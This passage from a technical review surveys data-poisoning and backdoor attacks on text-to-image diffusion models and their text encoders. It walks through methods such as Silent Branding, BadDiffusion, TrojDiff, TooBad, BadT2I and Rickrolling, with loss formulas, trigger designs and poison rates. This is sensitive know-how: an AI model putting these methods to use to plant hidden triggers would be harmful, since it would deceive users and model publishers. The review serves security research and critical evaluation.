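**Blending in the logo.** A logo pasted at random is easy to notice, and a model that trains on such pictures draws it like a watermark. The researchers therefore automated a more careful process:

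1. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion XL with DreamBooth so that it can draw the logo, using 20 to 30 pictures for each invented logo.
2. They add a little noise to the picture they want to poison and let this model remove it with the prompt "[V] logo pasted on it", where [V] is the identifier. After about three rounds the logo emerges somewhere it fits, for example on the back of a chair.
3. An object detector searches for anything that resembles a logo, and DINOv2 compares each candidate with the real one. The matching area becomes a mask.
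4. They return to the original picture and redraw only the masked area, with an adapter that matches the picture's style. A yellow logo in a black-and-white photograph thus turns grey.
5. They enlarge the area and redraw it once more with very little noise to sharpen the details.

The process fails on plain surfaces such as snowfields, and the researchers left such pictures out. For the larger of their two datasets, they also favoured visually complex pictures, in which a logo is easier to hide. An attacker can choose pictures this way only when assembling the dataset themselves.

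The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL with a LoRA on each of two datasets. One contained 3,000 pictures from a public collection made with Midjourney, and the other was a set of 78 tarot cards that people use to teach a model the cards' style. The researchers then generated 100 pictures from new prompts that did not mention a logo, and counted those in which their detector found the logo. The table gives averages over eight invented logos.

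| Share of training pictures with the logo | Logo found, Midjourney set | Logo found, tarot set |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

Even when every training picture contained a logo, fewer than half of the generated pictures did. People and the vision-language model GPT-4o each confirmed about 85 per cent of the logos the detector found, so some detections were probably false. This may still be enough for advertising, because a user generates many pictures and the attacker gains from each one that carries the logo. The attack gives much weaker control than Nightshade, which affects most pictures of its target.

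The attack needs far less poison if it is tied to common words. In one test, the researchers added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the poisoned pictures only. In another, they put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. With 5 per cent of the Midjourney set poisoned, or about 150 pictures, the logo appeared for 45.5 per cent of prompts that used the phrase and 48.5 per cent of prompts for backpacks. These rates are as high as those the attack achieved without such a tie when the whole set was poisoned. With 25 per cent poisoned, the rates rose to 65 and 78.5 per cent, but with 1 per cent poisoned they were below 10 per cent. The advantage again comes from concept sparsity, since few clean pictures in the set show backpacks.

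The attack also works on other models. When every training picture contained a logo, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reproduced it in 27.6 per cent of pictures after training on the Midjourney set and in 44.9 per cent after training on the tarot cards. For FLUX, a newer generator whose denoiser is a transformer, the figures were 23.9 and 33.9 per cent. Poisoned pictures can therefore influence both transformers and U-Nets, at least when the repeated content is plainly present in the pixels.

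The logo can spread further when people share a poisoned model's images. The researchers fine-tuned a clean model on unfiltered images from a poisoned one, and the clean model then drew the logo too. When half of those images contained the logo, the effect was about the same as poisoning half of a dataset.

*Silent Branding Attack* tested whether people notice poisoned pictures by asking participants to act as trainers who accept or reject pictures for a dataset. Each participant reviewed 25 poisoned pictures with the same logo and 25 originals, one at a time, after a warning that someone might have manipulated some of them. Participants rejected between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent of pictures as manipulated, with little difference between poisoned pictures and originals. They readily spotted logos that the researchers had pasted in at random. GPT-4o, given the same instructions, flagged somewhat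 more of the poisoned pictures than people did (the paper highlights a figure of 6.2 per cent), but it flagged originals at a similar rate.

The result for people is striking because every participant saw the same logo 25 times, although they did not know which logo to look for and judged each picture separately. When the researchers showed GPT-4o several pictures together and asked about the whole set, it could find the repeated logo and then kept finding it in later pictures. Combining four pictures into one image also often worked, though some poisoned pictures still went undetected. This check takes little computation for a set of 78 cards, but the researchers thought it would take too much for large collections and left a faster version to later work.

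Users had little reason to suspect the poisoned models. On the Midjourney set, the CLIP score was 0.313 after poisoned training and 0.314 after clean training. On the tarot set, poisoning reduced the similarity to the cards' style only from 0.880 to 0.872.

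## Backdoors in the denoising network

Poisoned pictures of dogs or of one person's face affect the output whenever a user asks for the affected word or subject, but a backdoor in the denoiser takes effect only when a trigger is present in the prompt or the starting noise. The first backdoor attacks put the trigger in the noise and targeted small models that take no prompt.

### Two ways of adding noise

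*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, CVPR 2023) introduced the BadDiffusion attack. The attacker trains or fine-tunes a model and publishes it. During training, most images go through the normal noising process, but a chosen share, called the poison rate, goes through a second process that starts from the attacker's target image and ends in noise containing the trigger.

Normal: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

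Backdoored: x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

These models work on pixels, so x₀ is a clean image; in a latent diffusion model it would be a latent. The target image, such as a cat, is y, and r is a clean training image with the trigger, such as a pair of eyeglasses, pasted onto it. As t grows, the weight of y falls to zero and the weight of r rises to one. One passage of the paper gives the weight of r as √(1 − ᾱₜ), which conflicts with the definition and with the derivation in the appendix.

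The attacker wants a model that reverses the second process when someone runs an unmodified sampler, the program that applies the denoiser step by step. At each step that program computes

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · (xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ) + fresh noise

where αₜ = 1 − βₜ. The denoiser's output ε_θ is the only part the attacker can influence.

Subtracting r from both sides of the backdoored formula shows what that output has to be:

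x′ₜ − r = √ᾱₜ · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

This is the normal process applied to the picture y − r. The sampler's formula would therefore be correct for x′ₜ − r, and adding r back gives the average that the next, less noisy picture should have:

(1/√αₜ) · (x′ₜ − (1 − √αₜ) · r − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε)

Compared with the normal step, this one also removes a little of r. The sampler has no such term, so BadDiffusion trains the denoiser to include it in its estimate of the noise. On poisoned examples, the loss becomes

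‖ε + √(1 − ᾱₜ)/(1 + √αₜ) · r − ε_θ(x′ₜ, t)‖²

while clean examples keep the usual loss. Because αₜ is very close to 1, the fraction is about half of √(1 − ᾱₜ). At high noise levels the denoiser thus learns to report the true noise plus roughly half of the picture that carries the trigger.

### One triggered sample

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a public generator of celebrity faces to produce a picture of a cat when the starting noise contained an image of eyeglasses. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the eyeglasses to the noise and runs the normal sampler.

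At the first step, the noise in each pixel is about as large as the trigger, so the trigger can be detected only across many pixels. Another trigger in the paper, a grey box of 14 by 14 pixels, covers 588 colour values. The average of 588 independent noise values has a standard deviation of only about 0.04, so a shift of 0.2 in all of them would be easy to detect. Smaller boxes should therefore work less well, which was mostly the case in the experiments. With a hat as the target image, the average squared error between the output and the hat was 0.01 for a box 18 pixels wide, 0.16 for 14 pixels and 0.23 for 4 pixels.

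Once the denoiser has learned the pattern, its estimate includes part of the trigger, so at each of the 1,000 steps the sampler subtracts slightly more of the glasses than it would with a clean model. The table follows one pixel, with invented values of 0.8 in the trigger and −0.5 in the cat.

| Weight of the cat (√ᾱₜ) | Weight of the trigger | Standard deviation of the noise | Average value of the pixel |
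|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.44 | −0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The glasses fade as the cat emerges. After a few hundred steps, the denoiser can presumably also use the half-formed cat to identify which of the two processes to reverse. If the starting noise contains no trigger, the denoiser's estimate contains no correction, and the model generates a face.

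In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that runs nine attacks under a common protocol, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of units in the first three convolutional layers of a model with this backdoor. At the start of generation, some units responded much more strongly to triggered noise than to clean noise. The difference shrank as generation went on, which fits the trigger's falling weight in the table.

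### How much poison BadDiffusion needs

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images, and fine-tuned a clean public model for 50 epochs. The next table shows the results for the grey box and the hat. SSIM measures the structural similarity between the output and the target image, and equals 1 when they are identical. FID is computed on images generated without the trigger.

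| Poison rate | Squared error | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.241 | 0.00 | 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.158 | 0.31 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 0.007 | 0.97 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 10.3 |
| 90% | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 19.1 |

The paper concludes that a poison rate of 5 per cent is enough for most combinations of trigger and target, but its figures for fine-tuning don't support this. At 5 per cent, the SSIM ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 over ten combinations, and only at 10 per cent did it exceed 0.9 in all of them. Training a model from scratch for 400 epochs with 5 per cent poison did give nearly perfect copies of the two targets tested. The face generator needed more poison, with the error falling from 0.385 to 0.003 at 20 per cent and to 0.00002 at 50 per cent.

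The FID may improve after the attack because the attacker's fine-tuning also trains the model further on clean images. Separating this effect from that of the poison requires comparison with a clean model fine-tuned in the same way without poison. The paper reports an FID of 28.59 for such a model and calls this better than the original 14.83. A lower FID is better, so at least one of these statements is wrong. In any case, a user who checks a downloaded model by its FID, as the paper's scenario assumes, would see nothing suspicious.

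Whatever the poison rate, the attacker has to run the training, because the attack needs the second noising process and the altered loss.

It is less clear who would supply the triggered noise, since a customer of an image service types a prompt and the service draws the noise itself. The researchers describe a more accessible route through inpainting, where a user uploads a damaged picture for the model to repair. Their backdoored model repaired uploaded pictures unless they contained the trigger, in which case it produced the target image.

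### Other targets and other samplers

*TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), which appeared at about the same time, lets the attacker choose among three kinds of result. The triggered model can produce varied pictures of one class from its training data, varied pictures of a class outside that data, or a single fixed image. The trigger can be a small patch, such as a white square in a corner, or a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, blended into the noise.

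The noising formulas of both attacks have the same three ingredients.

| Process | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise | Weight of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | √ᾱₜ | √(1 − ᾱₜ) | 0 |
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱₜ | √(1 − ᾱₜ) | 1 − √ᾱₜ |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱₜ | γ√(1 − ᾱₜ) | (1 − γ)√(1 − ᾱₜ) |

The parameter γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly TrojDiff blends the trigger into the noise. It keeps the mixture within roughly the same range of values as normal inputs. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, identifies the key difference between TrojDiff and BadDiffusion as how they treat the trigger, since TrojDiff gives it a separate schedule and BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule.

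The more important difference for an attacker is that TrojDiff requires more control at the time of use than BadDiffusion does. TrojDiff trains the denoiser to predict the plain noise ε even on poisoned examples, and puts the correction for the trigger into a special sampler. Users who run the normal sampler on normal noise get normal pictures. To obtain the target, someone has to supply triggered noise and also run the attacker's sampler.

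On a dataset of celebrity faces, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of up to 96.9 per cent when the target was a class from the training data. For target classes outside the training data, the rate was always above 98 per cent. When the target was a single image, the squared error was on the order of 0.0001. They tested the attack with both the original sampler and DDIM, which skips steps to save time.

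BadDiffusion works badly with such faster samplers. With a stop sign as the trigger and a 10 per cent poisoning rate, the error was 0.0095 with the original sampler and 0.128 with DDIM. A clean model scores 0.148 on the same measure, so the backdoor had almost no effect with DDIM. The researchers attribute this to DDIM's departure from the assumption that each step depends only on the one before. The derivation above suggests a more specific cause. In its deterministic form, and for small steps, DDIM subtracts about half as much of the estimated noise as the original sampler does. The denoiser would therefore have to add about the whole trigger to its estimate, instead of the half that BadDiffusion trains it to add.

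VillanDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) addressed this by treating the weights in the table as adjustable functions and deriving a general training loss from them. Lin and colleagues describe it as a unified framework that covers models with and without prompts, several fast samplers, and the older family of score-based models. It can also use a phrase in the prompt as the trigger. In their tests, VillanDiffusion still reproduced the target less accurately with three faster samplers and performed consistently worse on a score-based model.

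### Choosing the trigger by optimisation

Triggers such as stop signs and grey boxes are arbitrary choices. Truong and Le (2026), in *TooBad*, noticed that some triggers take far less training than others, and they search for an efficient one before the attack begins. Even a clean model produces some output from triggered noise, and if the trigger already pushes that output towards the target, training has less to change.

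They look for the trigger δ that minimises

E ‖a(t) · y + b(t) · ε − M(ε + δ, t)‖²

M(ε + δ, t) is the image a clean model produces by denoising the triggered noise down to step t. The first two terms together are the target image with the noise level for that step. The optimiser changes only δ, not the model's weights. After each update, it clips every value of δ to between −0.15 and 0.15 and sets all but the largest fifth of the values to zero. Fifty rounds take about five minutes. The attacker then fine-tunes the model with VillanDiffusion's noising process and the new trigger.

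Truong and Le compared TooBad with VillanDiffusion and with UIBDiffusion, a 2025 attack that derives a nearly invisible trigger from image classifiers instead of the generator. On CIFAR-10, they counted a generated picture as a success if it was close enough to the target, a fedora.

| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
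| 2% | 1% | 2% | 94% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

VillanDiffusion, like BadDiffusion, became reliable only at a poisoning rate of about 10 per cent. TooBad has a large advantage, which extends to a latent diffusion model of faces. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, TooBad's success rate on that model was 98 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for VillanDiffusion and 19 per cent for UIBDiffusion.

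Truong and Le's abstract reports a success rate above 85 per cent with 0.5 per cent poison, but the rate depends on the target. It was 83 per cent for a cat and 81 per cent for a stop sign. Score-based models were much more resistant. At 25 per cent poison, the lowest rate reported for them, TooBad succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the other two attacks always failed. The phrase "ultra-low poison rate" in the paper's title therefore applies to only one family of models.

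Truong and Le argue that lower poison rates turn a theoretical risk into a practical one, because attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the data. That argument does not fit their own scenario, in which the attacker fine-tunes and publishes the model and can therefore poison as much of the data as they like. On CIFAR-10, a poison rate of 0.2 per cent is 100 images, the same number that Nightshade needs, but posting those images online would not be enough to carry out TooBad.

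TooBad works faster than the other attacks and does less damage to normal outputs. With 5 per cent poison, it reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent within three to five epochs, or about 12 minutes at the reported pace. The other attacks needed 30 to 50 epochs and twice as much poison to approach that rate. Images generated without the trigger also had a better FID under TooBad than under the other attacks.

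Truong and Le also tested three defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from a suspicious model, and none detected TooBad or UIBDiffusion. When they removed the limit on the size of each value in the trigger, one defence detected every model and another detected most. The evasion thus comes mainly from the small size of the trigger and much less from the optimisation that makes TooBad fast. These are all the developers' own tests, against defences that nobody had adapted to such small triggers, and one of the defences is their own earlier work.

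### The attacks under one protocol

Lin and colleagues ran four attacks on models that take no prompt, using the same dataset (CIFAR-10), the same target (a cat) and a poison rate of 10 per cent. InviBackdoor, from 2024, optimises its trigger to be hard to see.

| Attack | Squared error | FID without the trigger | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.2 | 1.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.5 | 1.1 hours |
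| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23 hours |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours |

The benchmark replicates BadDiffusion fairly well. The original errors with 10 per cent poison were between 0.003 and 0.009. With 30 per cent poison, the benchmark's error fell to 0.00003, about the same as in the original.

In the benchmark, TrojDiff's error was several hundred times the figure its developers reported, and it stayed at 0.07 for every poison rate from 10 to 90 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that the rate matters little because TrojDiff adds poisoned examples to the dataset instead of replacing clean ones. That could explain why the error is constant but not why it is so high. If the benchmark ran the normal sampler on the triggered noise, the correction for the trigger would be missing, which would probably produce a constant error.

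The other large gap concerns BadDiffusion on celebrity faces. With eyeglasses as the trigger, a cat as the target and half of the data poisoned, Lin and colleagues measured an error of 0.26, compared with 0.00002 in the original paper. They fine-tuned for 50 epochs, while the original researchers used 100, and they suggest that more training might help. That explanation is doubtful because the FID was 57 in the benchmark and 7.5 in the original, and 50 fewer epochs should not make a good public model so much worse at drawing normal faces. The two experiments probably differed in something else, perhaps the starting model.

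### Triggers in the prompt

In a text-to-image model, an attacker can put the trigger in the prompt, which any user can type. The outcome can also vary much more than with a fixed image. Lin and colleagues sort backdoors by what the trigger does to the picture:

- it replaces the whole picture with a fixed image
- it adds a patch in a fixed place
- it adds an object, such as a zebra beside the requested dog
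- it replaces one object with another
- it changes the style

They added the third kind by adapting existing attacks. They also distinguish attacks by whether the target prompt adds, deletes or replaces words in the original.

BadT2I, which Zhai, Dong and colleagues published in 2023, covers patches, objects and styles. It uses a clean copy of the model as a teacher. In Lin and colleagues' notation, the attacker changes the weights of the backdoored model M̂ to minimise

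½ · ‖M̂(trigger prompt, ε) − T‖² + ½ · ‖M̂(clean prompt, ε) − M(clean prompt, ε)‖²

summed over many prompts and noise samples. M is the clean copy, whose weights stay fixed. The second term keeps the two models alike when the prompt contains no trigger. The first pulls the response to the trigger towards T, which depends on the type of backdoor:

| Backdoor | What T is |
|---|---|
| Pixel | The clean model's picture with a patch pasted onto it |
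| Object | The clean model's picture for a prompt with "dog" replaced by "cat" |
| Style | The clean model's picture for the prompt with the style added |

The attacker again controls the loss in BadT2I, although the paper's title uses the term "multimodal data poisoning". A developer who trained normally on the same pictures and captions would not use the teacher model or the second loss term.

Lin and colleagues tested BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 poisoned examples for each backdoor. They used GPT-4o to check whether each picture showed the attacker's target and what share of the prompt's other details it preserved. The pixel backdoor succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time and preserved 90 per cent of the other details. A style backdoor that turned pictures into black-and-white photographs succeeded 91 per cent of the time and preserved 91 per cent. The object backdoor, which changed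 dogs to cats, succeeded only 40 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues think that targets that conflict with the prompt are harder to install, since a picture of a dog can also have a corner patch or lack colour, whereas a cat has to replace the dog.

Several other attacks make the same switch from dog to cat. Two use personalisation to make a textual inversion token or a DreamBooth identifier that seems to stand for a dog produce a cat. The table also includes EvilEdit, which edits the weights without training, and RickRolling, which changes only the text encoder. The ViT column gives the success rate measured by a standard image classifier.

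| Attack | Success (GPT-4o) | Success (ViT) | Other details preserved | Training examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 97% | 95% | 6% | 25,600 | 5 minutes |
| Textual inversion | 89% | 76% | 30% | 6 | 39 minutes |
| EvilEdit | 61% | 37% | 85% | 0 | 17 seconds |
| DreamBooth | 51% | 43% | 60% | 6 | 44 minutes |
| BadT2I | 40% | 25% | 82% | 500 | 3.9 hours |

No attack does well in every column. RickRolling nearly always produces a cat but ignores almost everything else in the prompt, so a user who asked for a dog on a beach would probably notice. EvilEdit keeps the beach but often fails to produce the cat. Reporting the success rate without the preservation rate hides this trade-off.

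The measured success rate also depends on the evaluator. EvilEdit's is 61 per cent with GPT-4o and 37 per cent with the classifier. GPT-4o is asked whether the picture contains a cat, so a picture with both a dog and a cat counts as a success. The classifier gives each picture a single label, which for such a picture may be "dog".

VillanDiffusion with the text trigger "latte coffee" had an error of 0.001, the smallest of any attack that aims at a fixed image. Lin and colleagues had to poison 100 per cent of the training data and train for 29 hours, which only someone who controls the whole process could do.

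### A backdoor made of data alone

SilentBadDiffusion, which Wang, Shen and colleagues presented at ICML 2024, leaves the victim's training program unchanged. It aims to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture that is not in the training data. The attacker splits the picture into parts, places each part in a separate new picture and describes it in that picture's caption. A prompt that combines the descriptions is the trigger.

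Suppose the protected picture shows a robot with a dented copper head, holding a striped umbrella in front of a leaning tower. One poisoned picture might show the copper head on a different body in a kitchen, and another the umbrella on an empty beach. The captions are accurate, and no single picture resembles the original closely enough to raise suspicion. Normal training, with an unmodified loss, teaches the model to link each phrase to the visual element it describes. When a prompt contains all the phrases, the model combines those elements, much as it would for any prompt that lists several things.

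This attack therefore needs no second noising process, altered loss or access to the weights. Lu and colleagues' disguised pictures work only with a known image encoder. SilentBadDiffusion leaves the protected material visible in the pixels, so it should depend much less on the victim's encoder. But the victim's model must be able to combine the parts in the right arrangement.

This design works better on stronger models because they follow long prompts more faithfully, hence the paper's title, *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*. The pattern does not hold for all backdoors. When Lin and colleagues repeated their text-to-image attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.0, most worked less well than on version 1.5. Those attacks are meant to override what the model has learned about a prompt, whereas SilentBadDiffusion uses the model's normal ability to follow one. The benchmark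 did not include SilentBadDiffusion, so its success rate can't be compared directly with those in the tables above.

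## Poisoned text encoders and learned representations

An attacker who controls the text encoder can determine what a latent diffusion model generates without changing the denoiser or using any images. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022; published at ICCV 2023) introduced such attacks on text-to-image models.

In one attack scenario, the attacker downloads CLIP's text encoder, adds a backdoor and publishes the result at a web address that resembles the original one. Most people who download a text encoder use it as it is, so the backdoor does not have to survive further training.

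### Training a copy of the encoder

The attacker starts with two identical copies of the encoder. The teacher, E, keeps its original weights. Training changes only the student, Ẽ, which the attacker will publish. One loss keeps the student close to the teacher on a set X′ of ordinary prompts w:

L_utility = (1/|X′|) · Σ d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

The other ties the trigger to the attacker's target, using a different set X of prompts v:

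L_backdoor = (1/|X|) · Σ d(E(yₜ), Ẽ(v ⊕ t))

Here v ⊕ t is the prompt v with the trigger t inserted, and yₜ is a prompt that describes what the attacker wants. The distance d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. The student minimises L_utility + β · L_backdoor, with β = 0.1 in the main experiments.

Suppose the trigger is the Cyrillic letter о, which looks like the Latin o but has a different character code, and yₜ is "A photo of Rick Astley dancing". When the prompt "a boat on a lake" contains the Cyrillic letter, the second loss trains the student to produce vectors close to the teacher's vectors for yₜ. The denoiser then draws Astley instead of a boat. A malicious tool that offers to improve prompts could insert the letter without users noticing.

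Struppek and colleagues call this a target prompt attack, because it discards the entire original prompt. In their target attribute attack, a single word contains the trigger, and the teacher receives the same prompt with that word replaced by a description such as "black and white photo". The student learns to change the style but keep the subject.

Training takes 100 steps, each with 128 clean prompts and 32 triggered ones. The 3,200 "poisoned samples" in the paper are therefore lines of text that the attacker's program generates during training. With 64 triggered prompts per step, installing a backdoor took about 100 seconds on one V100 GPU.

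The next table shows why the attack needs both losses. The first numeric column gives the cosine similarity between a triggered prompt and the target, and the second gives the similarity between the two encoders on clean prompts. The last column shows how well the text encoder works in an image classifier, where CLIP's unmodified image encoder matches photographs to class names.

| Encoder | Triggered prompt and target | Clean prompts | FID | Classifier accuracy |
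|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.1 | 69.8% |
| β = 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 17.7 | 69.3% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.5 | 69.2% |
| β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 16.9 | 69.0% |
| β = 10 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.9 | 8.8% |
| No utility loss | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.5 | 2.2% |

Without the utility loss, the student reproduces the target almost perfectly but is useless for everything else. Any β between 0.05 and 1 gives a strong backdoor and barely changes results on clean prompts.

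Struppek and colleagues used a clean CLIP model to measure how well pictures generated from triggered prompts matched the target prompt. The similarity was 0.308, about the same as the 0.303 for pictures that a clean generator produced from target prompts. They report no attack success rate because they consider the outcome too varied for a single count. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, each with its own trigger character, and each trigger still produced the right target. Sometimes part of the original prompt remained in the picture, and the attacker had to replace more than one letter to remove it. Attribute attacks sometimes failed on people with a very distinctive appearance, such as celebrities.

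In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, this attack preserved only 6 per cent of the prompt's other details, probably because it replaces the entire prompt.

The method also has a protective use. If the trigger is a word associated with nudity and the target is an empty string, the encoder effectively ignores the word. Other phrases, such as "taking a shower", can still produce nude images.

### Models with several text encoders

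Newer generators often combine two or more text encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 uses two CLIP encoders and the much larger T5-XXL. The denoiser uses the output of all of them, so clean encoders might counteract a poisoned one.

*Tuning Just Enough* applied Struppek and colleagues' losses to each of three text encoders separately, then generated pictures with all seven possible combinations of poisoned encoders. The attacks aimed to replace the whole prompt, the style, an object, or an action. Poisoning fewer than three encoders sometimes worked as well as poisoning all three, and the smallest combination that did so depended on the goal. Training LoRA adapters on that combination, with fewer than 0.2 per cent of the encoders' weights, was also enough. An earlier attack, TWIST, had turned a dog into a cat in FLUX by changing only T5-XXL, one of its two text encoders. Additional encoders therefore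 offer little protection by themselves, though they can force the attacker to tamper with more than one file.

### Changing a single token's vector

Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made a much smaller change to the text encoder. They used textual inversion but paired the new token with the wrong pictures. For example, the attacker registers "[V] car" as a new token and trains its vector on four to six photographs of a particular dog. A prompt containing "[V] car" then produces images of that dog.

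The new token can also consist of ordinary words. After the attacker registers "beautiful car" as a token, the phrase produces images of the dog, while "beautiful" and "car" keep their usual meanings in other prompts. This trigger is harder to notice than a strange symbol, and an unsuspecting user might type it.

Huang and colleagues compared this with a DreamBooth backdoor, in which the text encoder stays frozen and the denoiser learns to link the existing tokens of "[V] car" to the dog. For each attack they generated 100 pictures and counted those that CLIP scored as closer to the attacker's object than to the object named in the prompt. Textual inversion succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of cases for all ten pairs of trigger and target, while DreamBooth ranged from 44 to 100 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to a conflict in DreamBooth, which trains the model to draw a dog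 from nearly the same vectors that it has already learned to draw as a car.

The two methods differed even more in their effect on ordinary prompts. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested object in images generated from prompts such as "a photo of backpack", averaged over the poisoned models.

| Requested object | Clean model | After textual inversion | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
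| Backpack | 98% | 99% | 9% |
| Bowl | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Can | 96% | 99% | 42% |
| Clock | 100% | 100% | 41% |
| Dog | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Car | 100% | 99% | 21% |
| Fridge | 94% | 99% | 6% |

The result for textual inversion follows from its design. The method changes only the new token's vector, so the encoder's output for a prompt without that token is exactly what it was before. The damage from DreamBooth is so severe that the settings may be partly responsible. The list of settings doesn't mention DreamBooth's second loss, which is meant to prevent such damage.

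Huang and colleagues also mixed dog pictures with ordinary car or fridge pictures in sets of six. With two dog pictures in the set, textual inversion produced a dog in 1 or 2 per cent of cases. With three, it produced one in 75 per cent of cases for "[V] car" and 49 per cent for "[V] fridge", and with five, in at least 98 per cent. Their attacker controls the training, so has no reason to include the car or fridge pictures. But the result suggests that an outsider trying to corrupt somebody else's personalisation in this way would have to supply about half of the pictures.

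### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Training changes weights throughout Struppek and colleagues' student encoder, so it is not guaranteed to encode every clean prompt as the teacher does. The utility loss only keeps the average difference small over the prompts used in training. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, by Shenyang Chen and Liuwan Zhu, examines whether the backdoor damages clean prompts that resemble the attacker's target.

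In their leading example, a trigger makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce black-and-white pictures. When given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" with no trigger, the clean model drew the cat in black and white, but the model with the backdoored encoder drew it in colour. The backdoor had damaged the model's response to requests for the style the attacker wanted it to produce.

Chen and Zhu define the drift of a prompt x as the difference between the vectors from the two encoders:

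Δf(x) = f_bd(x) − f_clean(x)

where f_bd is the backdoored encoder and f_clean the original. The Semantic Drift Score measures how far the direction of the vector has turned:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_bd(x))

It is 0 if the direction is unchanged and 1 if the two vectors are at right angles.

### Why neighbouring prompts might move

Chen and Zhu explain the drift with a standard approximation from calculus. Let x₀ be a prompt at the centre of the target, such as "black and white photo", and x₀ + δ a prompt close to it, such as "grayscale photo". Then

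Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J_Δ(x₀) · δ

J_Δ is the Jacobian of the drift, a matrix whose entries each give the rate at which one component of the drift changes with one component of the input. The formula treats prompts as points in a continuous space, although real prompts change by whole words.

According to their argument, the attack's two losses work against each other around the target, because one pulls triggered prompts towards the target's vectors while the other holds clean prompts in place. The target moves little, but the triggered prompts displace the prompts around it. In the bound on a prompt's drift, the first term, the target's own drift, is therefore small, while the second, the slope times the prompt's distance from the target, can be large. If the target drifts by 0.1 and the slope is 0.8, a prompt one unit away can drift by as much as 0.9. With a slope of 0.05, the same prompt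 would drift by no more than 0.15.

They did not compute the Jacobian but estimated its effect from small sets of similar prompts. For M neighbours xᵢ of a prompt x₀, the local sensitivity is

g(x₀) = (1/M) · Σ ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / (‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖ + small constant)

The numerator of g is the difference in drift between the two prompts, and the denominator is mainly their original distance, so g estimates the slope of the drift. For styles, the neighbouring prompt keeps the subject but describes the style differently, such as "a cat monochrome photo" for "a cat grayscale photo". For dogs, it uses another breed or another word for a dog.

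The sensitivity was higher around black-and-white prompts than around neutral ones. The differences in drift also lay mostly along a few directions, and the two strongest accounted for a larger share of the squared variation near the target. Chen and Zhu conclude that the backdoor stretches the space of text vectors locally, along a small number of axes. In the encoder's individual layers, the same pattern was clear for the black-and-white backdoor and much weaker for one that targeted dogs.

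These measurements fit the proposed shape of the damage but do not establish its cause. A simpler explanation is that the utility loss does little to protect black-and-white prompts because few captions in its general text collection mention that style. Adding such captions to the clean prompts during training would show how much of the drift comes from this gap. Neither explanation accounts for why the model errs by adding colour to images that should be black and white.

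### How large the drift was

To measure the drift, Chen and Zhu used prompts that contained no trigger. They combined 20 subjects, such as "a woman", "a bridge" and "a robot", with six descriptions of the target style, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo" for black and white. This gave 120 prompts for each style. Another 120 prompts with neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo", served as controls. For a backdoor that targeted dogs, they combined 20 breeds and synonyms with six neutral descriptions.

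| Target of the backdoor | Mean drift score relative to controls |
|---|---|
| Black and white | 9.43 times |
| Blurry | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

The ratios do not measure the absolute size of the drift, and a ratio can be large because the controls hardly moved. Drift also varied much more among the prompts near the target than among the controls, and a few of those prompts drifted very far. The average for the black-and-white set includes the target phrase, "black and white photo", along with its neighbours, so it cannot confirm that the target moves less than the prompts around it.

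Drift in the vectors matters to users only if it changes the pictures. Chen and Zhu generated a picture with each encoder from the same starting noise and calculated

Δs(x) = s(x, I_bd) − s(x, I_clean)

where s is the similarity between the prompt and the picture according to a clean CLIP model. A negative value means that the backdoored model follows the prompt less well. They then compared the average change in the two groups of prompts with Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different variances.

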